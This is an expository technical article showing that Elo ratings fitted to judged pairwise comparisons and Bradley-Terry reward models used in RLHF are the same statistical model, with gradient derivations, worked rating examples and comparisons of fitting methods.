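# Elo ratings from judged comparisons and Bradley-Terry reward models as the same statistical model

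## Judges, matches, ratings and reward models

An Elo rating is a number that summarises how a competitor has fared against rivals. The system comes from chess but can be applied to anything that can win or lose a comparison. A reward model, used in training AI systems, is a program, usually a neural network, that scores text or behaviour. Developers train it on many choices between two alternatives. Both are based on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparison that turns a record of wins and losses into a score for each competitor.

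This common basis matters in practice because developers now use Elo ratings to select prompts, programs and answers, with a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) judging which one wins each comparison. Some developers present the rating as a way to avoid using a reward model.

### One match

Suppose a language model has written two drafts of a letter, A and B, each rated 1000. A second language model reads both and picks A, so A's rating rises to 1016 and B's falls to 984. The ratings changed without anyone scoring either draft on its own or writing down what makes a letter good.

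In *Tournament of Prompts*, Nair, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) use steps of this kind in DEEVO, a system that rates prompts, the written instructions people give to a language model. Every prompt starts with a rating of 1000. The system pairs prompts at random, runs both on the same input, and has a language model debate the two outputs for several rounds before declaring a winner. The system then updates both ratings. A language model also combines the two prompts into a new one, and the highest-rated prompts pass into the next generation along with a quota of new prompts.

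A *match* is one comparison of two candidates, with the verdict as its result. The *judge* is whoever or whatever gives the verdict: a person, a crowd of paid annotators, a language model, or a fixed rule such as "the shorter program wins". One word can cover all of these because the rating formula uses only the verdict, and changes the ratings by the same amount whether an expert or a coin flip decided the match.

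### How a rating moves

Before each match, the Elo system computes an expected score for each side from the two current ratings. For candidate A against candidate B it is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two candidates with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. The number 400 is a chess convention that only sets the size of a point.

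After the match, the winner's actual score is 1 and the loser's is 0, or half a point each for a draw. Each rating then changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K, the *K-factor*, is a constant that sets how far one match can shift a rating. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) set K to 32 in *Elo-Evolve*, a method that trains a language model by competition against other models. The example of the two letters uses the same value, so A's win moves each rating by 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. If the same drafts meet again, A has an expected score of about 0.55, so it would gain only 14.5 points for a second win but lose 17.5 for a defeat. A large K makes ratings respond quickly to recent results but also fluctuate more. For the top chess players, K is 10. Király and Qian (2017), in *Modelling Competitive Sports*, note that users usually choose the constant by hand.

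The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every draft's rating would not change any expected score. A's rating of 1016 therefore measures how A compares with the other drafts in its pool, not how good a letter it is by any outside standard.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The model behind these numbers is simple. Give each candidate a positive strength, and let its chance of winning be its share of the two strengths added together. A candidate of strength 3 then beats a candidate of strength 1 three times in four. Most modern work uses the logarithm of the strength, written θ, and this is the candidate's *latent score*: a number that nobody observes and that one has to infer from results. In terms of θ,

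P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability and equals one half when the difference is zero. An Elo rating is a latent score in other units, given by R = constant + (400/ln 10)θ, so one unit of θ equals about 174 rating points.

Some authors use the two vocabularies interchangeably. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three responses. The second beats the first nine times in ten, the third beats the first two times in three, and the second beats the third nine times in eleven. Latent scores of 0, log 9 and log 2 reproduce all three figures exactly, and the paper calls these scores both a Bradley-Terry reward and an Elo score. On the chess scale, with the first response at 1000, the second would be rated about 1382 and the third about 1120.

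Chess results are partly a matter of chance because players have good and bad days. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one possible explanation of why human judges' verdicts are too. Each annotator has a personal bias but decides without any randomness, and the chance lies in which annotator gets the pair. On that reading, "the judge" is a whole population of annotators, and a probability of 0.7 means that 70% of them would pick the same response.

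The model is older than any of these uses. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a related model in which the difference between two candidates follows the normal (bell-shaped) curve. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo then wanted to rank chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. In a paper that scholars date to 1928 or 1929, he wrote down the formula above, in terms of strengths, and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, the field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula independently in 1952, and David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, report that statisticians noticed Zermelo's paper only in the mid-1960s. By then Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, had devised the ratings that the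 United States Chess Federation introduced in 1960 and the world federation adopted in 1970. Elo's own tables used the normal curve, while the formula with the 400 in it uses the logistic curve. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two curves usually give very similar fits in practice. Statisticians and rating-makers worked for decades without much contact, and Király and Qian describe the mathematical equivalence of their predictions as only recently noticed. In 2017, AI researchers used the same formula to train a neural network on comparisons.

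### Reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A reward formula is much harder to write for a simulated robot's backflip or a helpful answer to a question, although people can often tell which of two attempts is better.

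Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. Even at that speed, people could not supply the reward directly, because the learning program needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So the researchers trained a neural network to predict the contractors' choices and used its output as the reward. The program practised and learned from the network's scores while people compared clips of its recent attempts and the network trained on all the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did.

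That network is a reward model, and the procedure is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its inventors fitted the network with the Bradley-Terry formula and noted the similarity to Elo ratings in chess. Just as a difference in Elo points estimates the chance that one player defeats another, a difference in predicted reward estimates the chance that a person picks one clip over the other.

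RLHF later became a standard way of training chatbots. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number. They feed in a question and two responses, one that the judge chose and one that the judge rejected, and adjust the network to reduce the *pairwise logistic loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed winner. If the model gave the winner a 90% chance, the loss is about 0.1. At 50% it is about 0.7, and at 10% it is 2.3, so the loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong. An Elo update is a small step that reduces this same loss. After training, the reward model can score any response to any question without a judge, and reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards responses that score highly.

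### Proxy scores and true quality

Reinforcement learning is one way to use a score. Another is *best-of-n* selection, in which a developer draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A third is evolutionary search, which maintains a population of candidates and, in each generation, makes altered copies of them and drops the weaker ones. The score that determines which candidates survive is the *fitness function*, which in DEEVO is the Elo rating.

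All of these scores are proxies for *true quality*, which is often slow, expensive or impossible to measure. The designer wants a letter that gets the tenant's deposit back, or a program that still gives correct results on next month's data. Researchers who study the gap between a proxy and true quality need a stand-in for true quality, such as a test with known answers or a "gold" score that the selection procedure never uses. In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues used the score in the underlying task as the stand-in. They replaced the human with an artificial judge that always preferred the clip with the higher score, so they could compare what the program had learned with that score.

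A little selection on a reasonable proxy usually improves true quality. *Overoptimization* occurs when raising the proxy score further no longer improves true quality, or reduces it. Researchers commonly quantify how strongly a procedure has optimized using the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected or trained outputs has moved from the starting one. It is zero if the distribution is unchanged, and it grows as the procedure favours outputs that the original system would rarely have produced.

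### The claim, and three kinds of error

Nair and colleagues write that their use of Elo avoids the need for a hand-made or learned fitness function or reward model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, call a similar scheme "completely reward-free". Zhao and colleagues, who use Elo ratings only to choose opponents, say that their method removes the dependence on the Bradley-Terry model altogether. These descriptions are accurate in that nobody in these projects trains a separate scoring network on a stock of human preferences. But a system that selects candidates by Elo uses a latent score fitted to a judge's verdicts, and a reward model supplies the same kind of score. Whether judged Elo escapes the weaknesses of reward models depends on the weakness, because a fitted score can go wrong in three different ways.

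*Judge error* is the gap between the judge's preferences and true quality. If the judge of a baking contest has a sweet tooth, the sweetest cake wins even if everyone else finds it cloying, and a hundred more tastings by the same judge would give the same result. Language models used as judges can be biased too. Zhao and colleagues guarded against a possible bias toward longer responses by setting the reward to zero whenever a response was more than 300 words longer than the opponent's.

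*Estimation error* is the gap that too few or noisy matches leave between the fitted score and the judge's own preferences. A baking judge with a cold might taste two cakes once each and pick the one she would normally place second. A few more tastings on other days would correct this. The amount of data varies widely between uses. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models. It had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In the data for a typical reward model, each response appears in only one comparison.

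Judge error and estimation error are easily confused. *AutoSG* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes problem-solving programs and a judged Elo tournament picks the final one. The paper credits pooling many matches with reducing both the judge's randomness and its position bias, a tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears in the question. Randomness does average out, but position bias does so only if the order varies so that each candidate gains from it about as often as it loses. A preference for long programs would remain after any number of matches, because it depends on the program itself rather than its position.

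*Extrapolation error* is the error a reward model makes on candidates unlike those in its training data. An assistant who has watched the baking judge for years can predict her mark for any sponge cake, but if he has to score a rye loaf in her absence, he has no relevant experience. He might mark it down for having no icing. An Elo table cannot make this error, because a new draft keeps its starting rating until the judge has compared it with something. That rating also gives no useful information about the draft. Judged Elo and reward models therefore share judge error and, in part, estimation error, but only reward models have extrapolation error.

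## Why an Elo update is a gradient step on the reward-model loss

A reward model is trained by gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, on the pairwise logistic loss. Each step computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each adjustable number in the model increases, and then moves every number a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. A constant called the learning rate sets the length of the step. When each step uses one example instead of the whole dataset, the method is called stochastic gradient descent. For a single match under the Bradley-Terry model, it gives exactly the formula that updates Elo ratings after every match, and the K-factor is the learning rate expressed on the Elo rating scale.

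### The gradient for one match

Take two candidates, i and j, with latent scores θ_i and θ_j. The model gives i a winning chance of

p = σ(θ_i − θ_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Let s be the actual score of i, which is 1 if the judge picks i and 0 if the judge picks j. The pairwise logistic loss is then −log p when i wins and −log(1 − p) when j wins. One line covers both cases:

loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

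With w for the winner and l for the loser, this is −log σ(θ_w − θ_l), the form that most papers on RLHF print.

The next step needs one fact about the logistic function, which is that its slope at z equals σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Suppose i wins. The derivative of −log p with respect to θ_i is then −(1/p) × p(1 − p). The p cancels and leaves −(1 − p). If j wins instead, the derivative of −log(1 − p) is (1/(1 − p)) × p(1 − p), which leaves p. Both results equal −(s − p). The score of j enters the model with a minus sign, so its derivative has the opposite sign:

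∂loss/∂θ_i = −(s − p)

∂loss/∂θ_j = +(s − p)

No other candidate's score appears in the loss, so every other derivative is zero. Gradient descent subtracts the learning rate, η, times the derivative:

θ_i ← θ_i + η(s − p)

θ_j ← θ_j − η(s − p)

This is the Elo rule in different units, with η in the place of K.

A surprising result can produce an arbitrarily large loss, but the size of the step never exceeds η, because s − p always lies between −1 and 1. The update after a match always shifts the rating gap in the winner's favour, so it lowers the loss on that match whatever the value of K, though it may raise the loss on earlier matches.

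A judge may not give the same verdict every time. If the judge would pick i in 70% of repeated matches, the average of s is 0.7 and the average step is proportional to 0.7 − p. The scores therefore drift until the model also predicts 70%, after which the steps average to zero. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook on image-generating systems with a section on RLHF, describes this using the KL divergence, which here measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the judge's verdict frequencies. Minimising the logistic loss is equivalent to minimising that divergence, so Elo ratings and reward models both try to reproduce how often the judge prefers one option to another.

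### From latent scores to rating points

The conversion R = constant + (400/ln 10)θ multiplies θ by about 173.7. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) uses it with a constant of 1500 to turn the verdicts of language-model judges into ratings. Both scales give the same predicted probability, because e raised to the difference in θ equals 10 raised to 1/400 of the difference in R.

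Multiplying the gradient step by 173.7 gives

R_i ← R_i + 173.7 × η × (s − p)

and so K = 173.7 × η. A K-factor of 32 is a learning rate of about 0.184 in latent scores, and the K of 10 for top chess players is a learning rate of about 0.058.

Differentiating the loss with respect to R rather than θ gives a gradient 173.7 times smaller, so reproducing K = 32 then takes a learning rate of about 5,560. This is also correct, because a learning rate depends on the units of the parameter it updates. Published derivations use different units. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, stay on the chess scale and absorb the extra factor into the learning rate. Changing the 400 does not affect the predictions if the learning rate changes to match. The world football federation uses 600 in its version, and Szczecinski and Tihon (2021), in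 *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, prove that the right scale cannot be determined from results.

Szczecinski and Tihon give K a second meaning. They treat each player's skill as uncertain, with a bell-shaped spread of plausible values, and update that spread after every game. Holding the spread constant and dropping a term for the curvature of the loss gives the Elo rule, with K in place of the variance. On this reading, K = 32 corresponds to an uncertainty of about 75 points (one standard deviation) in each rating, and K = 10 to about 42 points. This explains why rating systems often lower K for players who have played many games.

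### One match worked both ways

Suppose two drafts of a letter are rated 1600 and 1500, K is 32, and the judge prefers the higher-rated draft. In the right-hand column, the same match is a training example for a reward model, where a score of zero corresponds to a rating of 1500.

| | Elo rating | Latent score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the match | 1600 and 1500 | 0.576 and 0 |
| Favourite's expected score | 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.640 | σ(0.576) = 0.640 |
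| Actual minus expected score | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Step size | K = 32 | η = 0.184 |
| Change | 11.5 up, 11.5 down | 0.0663 up, 0.0663 down |
| After the match | 1611.5 and 1488.5 | 0.642 and −0.066 |

Multiplying the 0.0663 change in latent score by 173.7 gives 11.5 rating points. Before the update, the loss on this match was −log 0.640, or 0.446. The update raises the favourite's expected score to 0.670 and lowers the loss to 0.400. If the judge had picked the weaker draft, the loss would have been 1.022 and each rating would have moved by 20.5 points.

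### Who made the connection

Elo did not derive his rule as a gradient step. Király and Qian quote his remark that "the logic of the equation is evident without algebraic demonstration", and they found no concise theoretical justification in later work either. They supplied one by differentiating the log-probability of a single result, which gives the actual score minus the predicted score, and identifying K as the learning rate. One can then choose K by testing how well the resulting ratings predict later matches, instead of setting it by hand.

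Two years later, Szczecinski and Djebbi derived the Elo update in full from the likelihood of a series of games, and credited Király and Qian with the earlier observation. The result has since become teaching material. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* presents Elo as stochastic gradient ascent on the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, which is the same as gradient descent on the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the result in two sentences.

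Christiano and colleagues had already noted the link between Elo ratings and reward models. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) traces the standard reward-model loss to the Bradley-Terry model and calls that model the foundation of the classical Elo system. Elo ratings and reward models use the same loss, and differ only in that a reward model uses a network in place of the list of scores.

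### From a table of scores to a network

An Elo system stores its scores in a table with one number per candidate. A reward model instead computes a score r(x, y) from the prompt x and the response y, using weights that all prompts and responses share. For two responses y_i and y_j to the same prompt, the predicted probability is

p = σ(r(x, y_i) − r(x, y_j))

and the loss is the same function of p and s as before. What training adjusts is now the weights. The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient in two parts, first how the loss depends on the two scores, then how the scores depend on the weights:

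gradient of loss = −(s − p) × [∇r(x, y_i) − ∇r(x, y_j)]

Here ∇r gives the rate at which a score changes with each weight. The first factor, s − p, is the same as in the Elo update. A gradient step adds η(s − p) times the bracketed term to the weights, so they change very little when the predicted probability p is close to the result s, and more as the gap grows.

Elo is the case where the weights are the table itself. Increasing θ_i by one raises only the score of i, by one. The bracket then holds a 1 for candidate i, a −1 for candidate j and zeros for all other candidates, and the step becomes the pair of updates derived above. Szczecinski and Djebbi use the same list to record who played whom. Király and Qian accurately describe Elo as a one-layer neural network, though its only input is the identity of the two players.

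A small example makes the effect of shared weights visible. Let a very simple reward model score letters to a landlord by two features:

r = 0.5 × (clauses of the lease cited) + 0.076 × (length in hundreds of words)

Draft A cites one clause in 300 words and scores 0.728. Draft B cites none in 200 words and scores 0.152. The gap is 0.576, so A has an expected score of 0.640, as in the match above. The judge picks A. The drafts differ by one clause and one hundred words, so with η = 0.184 both weights rise by 0.066. A now scores 0.993 and B scores 0.285. The gap has widened by 0.133, as it did under the Elo update, but B's score has risen even though B lost. Draft C, which cites no clause in 500 words, has risen from 0.380 to 0.712 without being part of the comparison. That is a gain of 58 points on the chess scale, five times what the winner of an Elo match with the same odds would gain.

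The loss depends only on the gap between A's and B's scores, and the shared weights determine how the other scores change. In an Elo table, C's rating would not have changed. With other features, the gap between A and B would have widened by more or less than 0.133, because the size of the change depends on how much the two responses' features differ. Shared weights also let a reward model score responses that no judge has compared.

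Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to Stanford's course, it is a Bradley-Terry fit in which a response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the probability that the chatbot in training gives the response divided by the probability that the original chatbot gave it. The same chain rule applies, and the same (s − p) multiplies the gradient.

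### What is identical

An Elo update with K-factor K is one step of stochastic gradient descent on the pairwise logistic loss of the match just played, for a reward model with one free parameter per candidate. The learning rate is K × (ln 10)/400. The identity is exact for any K, whether or not the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. If the two sides have different K-factors, each parameter has its own learning rate.

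An ordinary reward model shares with Elo the formula that turns a score difference into a probability, the loss, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the two scores. The rest of the training procedure usually differs. The example code in Lambert's textbook averages the loss over a batch of comparisons before each step, whereas Elo updates after each match. Many trainers also use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to its gradients so far, so the update is no longer a fixed multiple of s − p. Lambert reports that developers usually go through the training comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting, and an ordinary Elo system likewise uses each match once.

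Elo ratings and reward-model scores also differ in their arbitrary constants. An Elo pool has one constant, shared by all its ratings. A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so one could add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. We therefore can't conclude from the comparisons alone that a poem scoring 2 is better than a piece of code scoring 1. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a related objection to applying the chess model to RLHF. Prompts come from many domains, and some are harder to judge than others, so using one model for all of them is like using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. A one-unit gap means a 73% chance of winning in every domain, so if judges find poems harder to tell apart than sums, the same difference in quality will produce a smaller gap between poems.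 This affects what the scores mean but not the algebra of the update.

Many ratings that AI researchers publish as Elo are fitted to all the comparisons at once rather than updated after each match. For each of their judges, Kargi and Salinas took about 25,000 judged comparisons among 55 language models, searched for the scores that minimise the total loss, and converted those scores to the chess scale. The gradient of the total loss is the sum of the single-match gradients, so at the minimum, with nothing else in the objective, each candidate's actual points equal the sum of its expected scores. Kargi and Salinas also add a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which pulls them all towards zero. The classical Elo rule has no such penalty. In work of this kind, "Elo" refers to the scale and the statistical model, and the order of the matches does not affect the ratings.

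The Bradley-Terry formula does not include ties, but an Elo system gives each side half a point for one. Setting s to one half in the loss gives a derivative of −(½ − p), so the update rule still follows. Kargi and Salinas handle ties this way, and record one whenever their judge's preference flips after the two answers swap places. But with ties, p can no longer be the probability of winning. Szczecinski and Djebbi derived the model of wins, losses and draws that makes the half-point rule a proper gradient step. In their model a win has probability p², a loss (1 − p)² and a draw 2p(1 − p), so the expected score is still p. For ratings of 1600 and 1500, the favourite wins 41% of the time, draws 46% and loses 13%, and two equal candidates draw half their matches. Few contests have results like these. In ten seasons of English Premier League football, Szczecinski and Tihon found draws in about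 a quarter of matches. A judge who almost never declares a tie does not fit the model either, but the simple win-or-lose formula works well enough in that case.

### Ratings that follow a different rule

The derivation relied on a cancellation that is special to the logistic curve. For any other S-shaped curve F that turns a score difference z into a probability, the derivative of the log-probability contains an extra factor:

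(s − F(z)) × F′(z) / [F(z)(1 − F(z))]

For the logistic curve, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are equal, so it drops out. Only logistic curves keep the fraction constant.

When Elo worked with Thurstone's normal curve, he multiplied the surprise by a constant too. Szczecinski and Tihon point out that this leaves out the extra factor in the gradient step for Thurstone's model. That factor is about 1.6 for an even match and 2.4 when the players are two standard deviations apart, so a true gradient step would have moved ratings further after a big upset than Elo's rule did. His original system was a sensible rule of thumb, and it became stochastic gradient descent on its own model's loss only when rating-makers switched to the logistic curve, which nearly everyone now uses. In Szczecinski and Tihon's simulation of 1,000 games among 20 players, which used the normal curve, ratings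 fitted with the Bradley-Terry model gave forecasts about as good as those from the correct model.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent exception because it uses a different loss. In its experiments, language models argued for opposing answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. The paper rates 20 debaters by how often the judge chose each one's answer. It calls these Elo ratings and uses the usual formula with the 400 in it, but fits them by minimising the squared difference between predicted and observed win rates. For a single match, the derivative of the squared error is −2(s − p) × p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so a confident but wrong prediction has little effect on the ratings.

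In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) deliberately drop the logarithm. Their loss is the probability that the model gave to the loser winning, σ(θ_l − θ_w), which is a smooth approximation to the number of pairs that a ranking puts in the wrong order. The derivative of this loss contains only p(1 − p). They present the method as an alternative to Elo and use its scores only to order the candidates.

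The table compares how much a single win changes the scores under each rule, scaled so that a win between opponents with equal scores counts as 1. The left column gives the probability the model assigned to the eventual winner before the comparison.

| Winner's predicted chance | Elo and reward-model loss | Gradient of Thurstone's model | Squared error | Loss without the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
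| 90% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 2.20 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 3.34 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Elo's original normal-curve rule has the same figures as the first column of results, because it also used the difference between the actual and predicted scores without any extra factor. The contrast is sharpest in the bottom row, where a candidate with a 1% chance wins. Compared with an even match, the Elo update is almost twice as large, while the squared-error gradient is about a thirteenth as large. A single unlikely verdict, or a mistake by the judge, therefore affects an Elo rating or a reward model much more than a squared-error fit.

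If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and there are many matches, squared error and the logistic loss lead to the same scores. The scores differ when matches are few or when no set of scores can reproduce the judge's choices. For the debaters, the choice of method seems to have made little difference. Khan and colleagues recomputed their ratings with TrueSkill, a rating system based on the normal curve. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.989 or higher for every judge, and the rankings did not change.

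## Where the two methods differ: fitting and generalisation

The gradient formula covers one match, but the quality of a whole set of scores also depends on how the fitting procedure combines the steps. An Elo system takes one step per match, in the order of play, and normally does not shorten the steps over time. This adds estimation error that does not come from the judge. The methods also differ on candidates the judge has never compared with anything. A reward model can score such a candidate from its text, but an Elo table has no information about it.

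### One pass with a constant step

Suppose drafts A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, the ratings go to 1016 and 984, and B's win then counts as a mild upset worth 17.5 points. B finishes at 1001.5 and A at 998.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead by the same margin. A three-point gap hardly matters, but longer runs can produce much larger gaps. If A wins ten matches in a row and then loses ten, B ends about 130 points ahead. That gap implies that B will win 68% of future matches, although B has won exactly half.

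A maximum-likelihood fit finds the scores that make all the results together most probable, which are also the scores that minimise the total loss. Match order therefore has no effect, and A and B get equal scores in all these cases. Reward-model training falls between this and Elo updating. Like Elo, it usually makes one pass through the data, but it uses shuffled batches and typically takes smaller steps towards the end.

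Elo ratings keep fluctuating even when results arrive in random order. Each match adds random error. A win scores 1 and a loss 0, so even a correct prediction of 50% misses by half a point. Each match also removes part of the accumulated error, since an overrated draft loses more for a defeat than it gains for a win. The two effects balance when the rating gap between two equally good drafts has a standard deviation of about √(173.7 × K) points. That is 75 points for K = 32 and 42 for K = 10, however many matches the drafts have played. A smaller K reduces the noise but makes the ratings adjust more slowly. In even matches, the effect of one result on a draft's rating halves after about 15 further matches at K = 32 and about 48 at K = 10.

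Chess federations have good reason to accept this noise, because players improve and decline, so old results must count for less if a rating is to reflect current strength. A draft of a letter does not change, so giving its old matches less weight only discards evidence. A constant step makes more sense when the candidate is still learning, like the language model that Zhao and colleagues train by competition.

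### How accurate the ratings are

In *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) prove how close Elo comes to the right answer despite the constant step. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Elo is such a process if the system draws the pairs at random, because the next ratings depend only on the current ratings and the next result. The proof assumes that the candidates have fixed true scores and that results follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also uses a slightly altered Elo, which keeps every latent score between −M and M. After an initial period, the ratings averaged over the next t matches satisfy, with high probability,

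mean squared error ≤ C × e^(4M)/(λn) × (η + (log n)²/(λt))

Here n is the number of candidates, η is the learning rate, C is a constant, and λ measures how quickly a result in one part of the pool affects ratings elsewhere. The second term in the bracket shrinks as matches accumulate but the first does not, so getting more accuracy from more matches also requires lowering η. If η is set in proportion to the second term, the error falls about as fast as in a well-known bound for maximum-likelihood fitting, apart from a logarithmic factor. In a well-connected pool, the number of matches needed per candidate barely grows with the size of the pool.

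This is a strong result for a rule that Elo designed for hand calculation, but it gives rates, not usable margins of error. Even if all true ratings lie within 174 points of the average (M = 1), the factor e^(4M) is about 55. The result also applies to ratings averaged over time, so a system that selects candidates by their current ratings gets no benefit from the averaging. The bound on the variance of a current rating is proportional to η.

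Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti also show that long-run Elo ratings are biased, meaning that even their average differs from the true scores. The logistic curve flattens at the ends, so a fluctuating gap between two ratings gives less extreme win probabilities on average than a steady gap of the same average size. The average gap therefore has to be slightly too wide to match the judge's verdicts. For two candidates who meet only each other, with a true gap of 382 points (a 90% chance of winning for the stronger one), I estimate from the curvature of the logistic function that K = 32 widens the gap by roughly 13 points.

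*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how the order of votes affects Elo ratings, using votes from Chatbot Arena. Dropping voters with fewer than 50 votes left 4,321 votes by 42 people on 20 models. Shuffling these votes and rerunning Elo changed the ratings enough to blur the order of models of similar strength. A maximum-likelihood fit, called m-ELO in the paper, gave the same ratings for any order. Elo ratings averaged over 1,000 shuffles predicted votes almost exactly as well as the maximum-likelihood fit, with a mean squared error of 0.1238 against 0.1234. The instability therefore comes from making a single pass through the votes, and averaging over many orders largely removes it.

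The averaged Elo ratings and the maximum-likelihood fit disagreed about koala-13b and vicuna-7b. Elo put koala ahead, while the maximum-likelihood fit put vicuna ahead. Liu and colleagues conclude that vicuna is stronger and that Elo gave koala too much credit for its many wins over weak models. Their counts are less conclusive. Vicuna won more of its matches against the stronger models (24% to koala's 18%), but koala won more against the weaker models (71% to 61%) and won ten of their direct matches to vicuna's nine. The two models are probably too close for these votes to show which is stronger.

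Fitting all the matches at once does not protect against bad votes. When Liu and colleagues corrupted some voters' votes, m-ELO's rankings were about as inconsistent as Elo's. Their full method, am-ELO, cut the inconsistency to 30% of that level by estimating each voter's reliability along with the ratings. It measures reliability by agreement with the overall ranking, so it can discount a careless voter but cannot correct judge error, a bias that most voters share.

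Maximum likelihood has a weakness when matches are few. If a draft has won every match, a higher score always makes the results more probable, so no finite score is best. Elo gives such a draft a finite rating because each update is limited in size. A penalty on large scores, like the one Kargi and Salinas use, also keeps the score finite.

There is some evidence from chess that such penalties matter. Sismanis (2010), in *How I won the "Chess Ratings — Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition*, describes a system trained on about 65,000 games and tested on about 8,000 from the following five months. It went through the training games 50 times in shuffled order with shrinking steps, gave recent games more weight, and pulled each player's rating towards the average rating of that player's opponents. The pull mattered most for players with few games. The system predicted the test games better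 than ordinary Elo and every other entry. Sismanis credits the pull above all, but the result doesn't isolate its effect, because the system changed several things at once and also minimised squared error instead of the logistic loss.

### Closed pools and newcomers

When both sides of a match have the same K-factor, the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so the average rating in the pool stays constant. If every draft in the pool became twice as persuasive, the average would still be 1000. Scores fitted to all the matches at once are determined only up to an additive constant, so *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sets their average to zero by convention.

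The average rating of a pool can rise just because drafts enter and leave it. If ten drafts average 1000 and the five weakest, which average 950, are dropped, the remaining five average 1050. Adding five new drafts at the default rating of 1000 brings the pool's average to 1025 before the judge has read any of them. A rising average across generations is therefore not evidence that the drafts are getting better. Measuring progress requires keeping some old drafts in the pool and having the judge compare the new ones with them.

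Scores for two groups of candidates are comparable only if matches link the groups. Ameli and colleagues therefore assume that the comparison graph, which has a point for each candidate and a line between any two that have met, is connected. Without a link, adding 500 points to every score in one group would leave the fit unchanged. A reward model has an arbitrary constant for each prompt for the same reason, since responses to different prompts are not compared with each other.

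Elo ratings can be slow to reflect the gap between two groups of players when few matches link them. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti simulated two leagues of 20 players each, in which only one pair of players from different leagues could meet. The stronger league was about 174 points better on average, all ratings started equal, and K was about 17. Matches within a league only redistribute its points, so the leagues could separate only through that one pairing. The stronger league needed to gain about 1,740 points in total, at no more than 17 points a match, which takes at least 100 cross-league matches. If the system draws evenly from the 381 possible pairings, that requires about 38,000 matches overall. In the simulations, ratings converged much faster when the linking pair played more often. An evolutionary search can create the same bottleneck if it compares drafts mostly with others from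 the same generation.

New drafts pose a smaller version of this problem. Each one starts at 1000, whatever its quality, so it ranks above every established draft that has fallen to 990. Suppose a new draft's correct rating is 1200 and its opponents are correctly rated at 1000. With K = 32, it gains on average about 8 points from its first match, reaches about 1068 after ten matches, and needs about 17 to get halfway to 1200. A higher K for new drafts speeds this up but makes their ratings noisier. It also means that when a new draft plays an established one, the winner's gain no longer equals the loser's loss.

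### Scoring text that no judge has compared

The data used to train reward models would be almost useless in an Elo table. With one match per response, every winner would finish at 1016 and every loser at 984. Fitting the table by maximum likelihood wouldn't help, because each pair would be isolated from the others and every winner would be unbeaten. Sun and colleagues note that estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, about as many as sorting N items takes. Reward-model data usually contain only N/2 comparisons for N responses.

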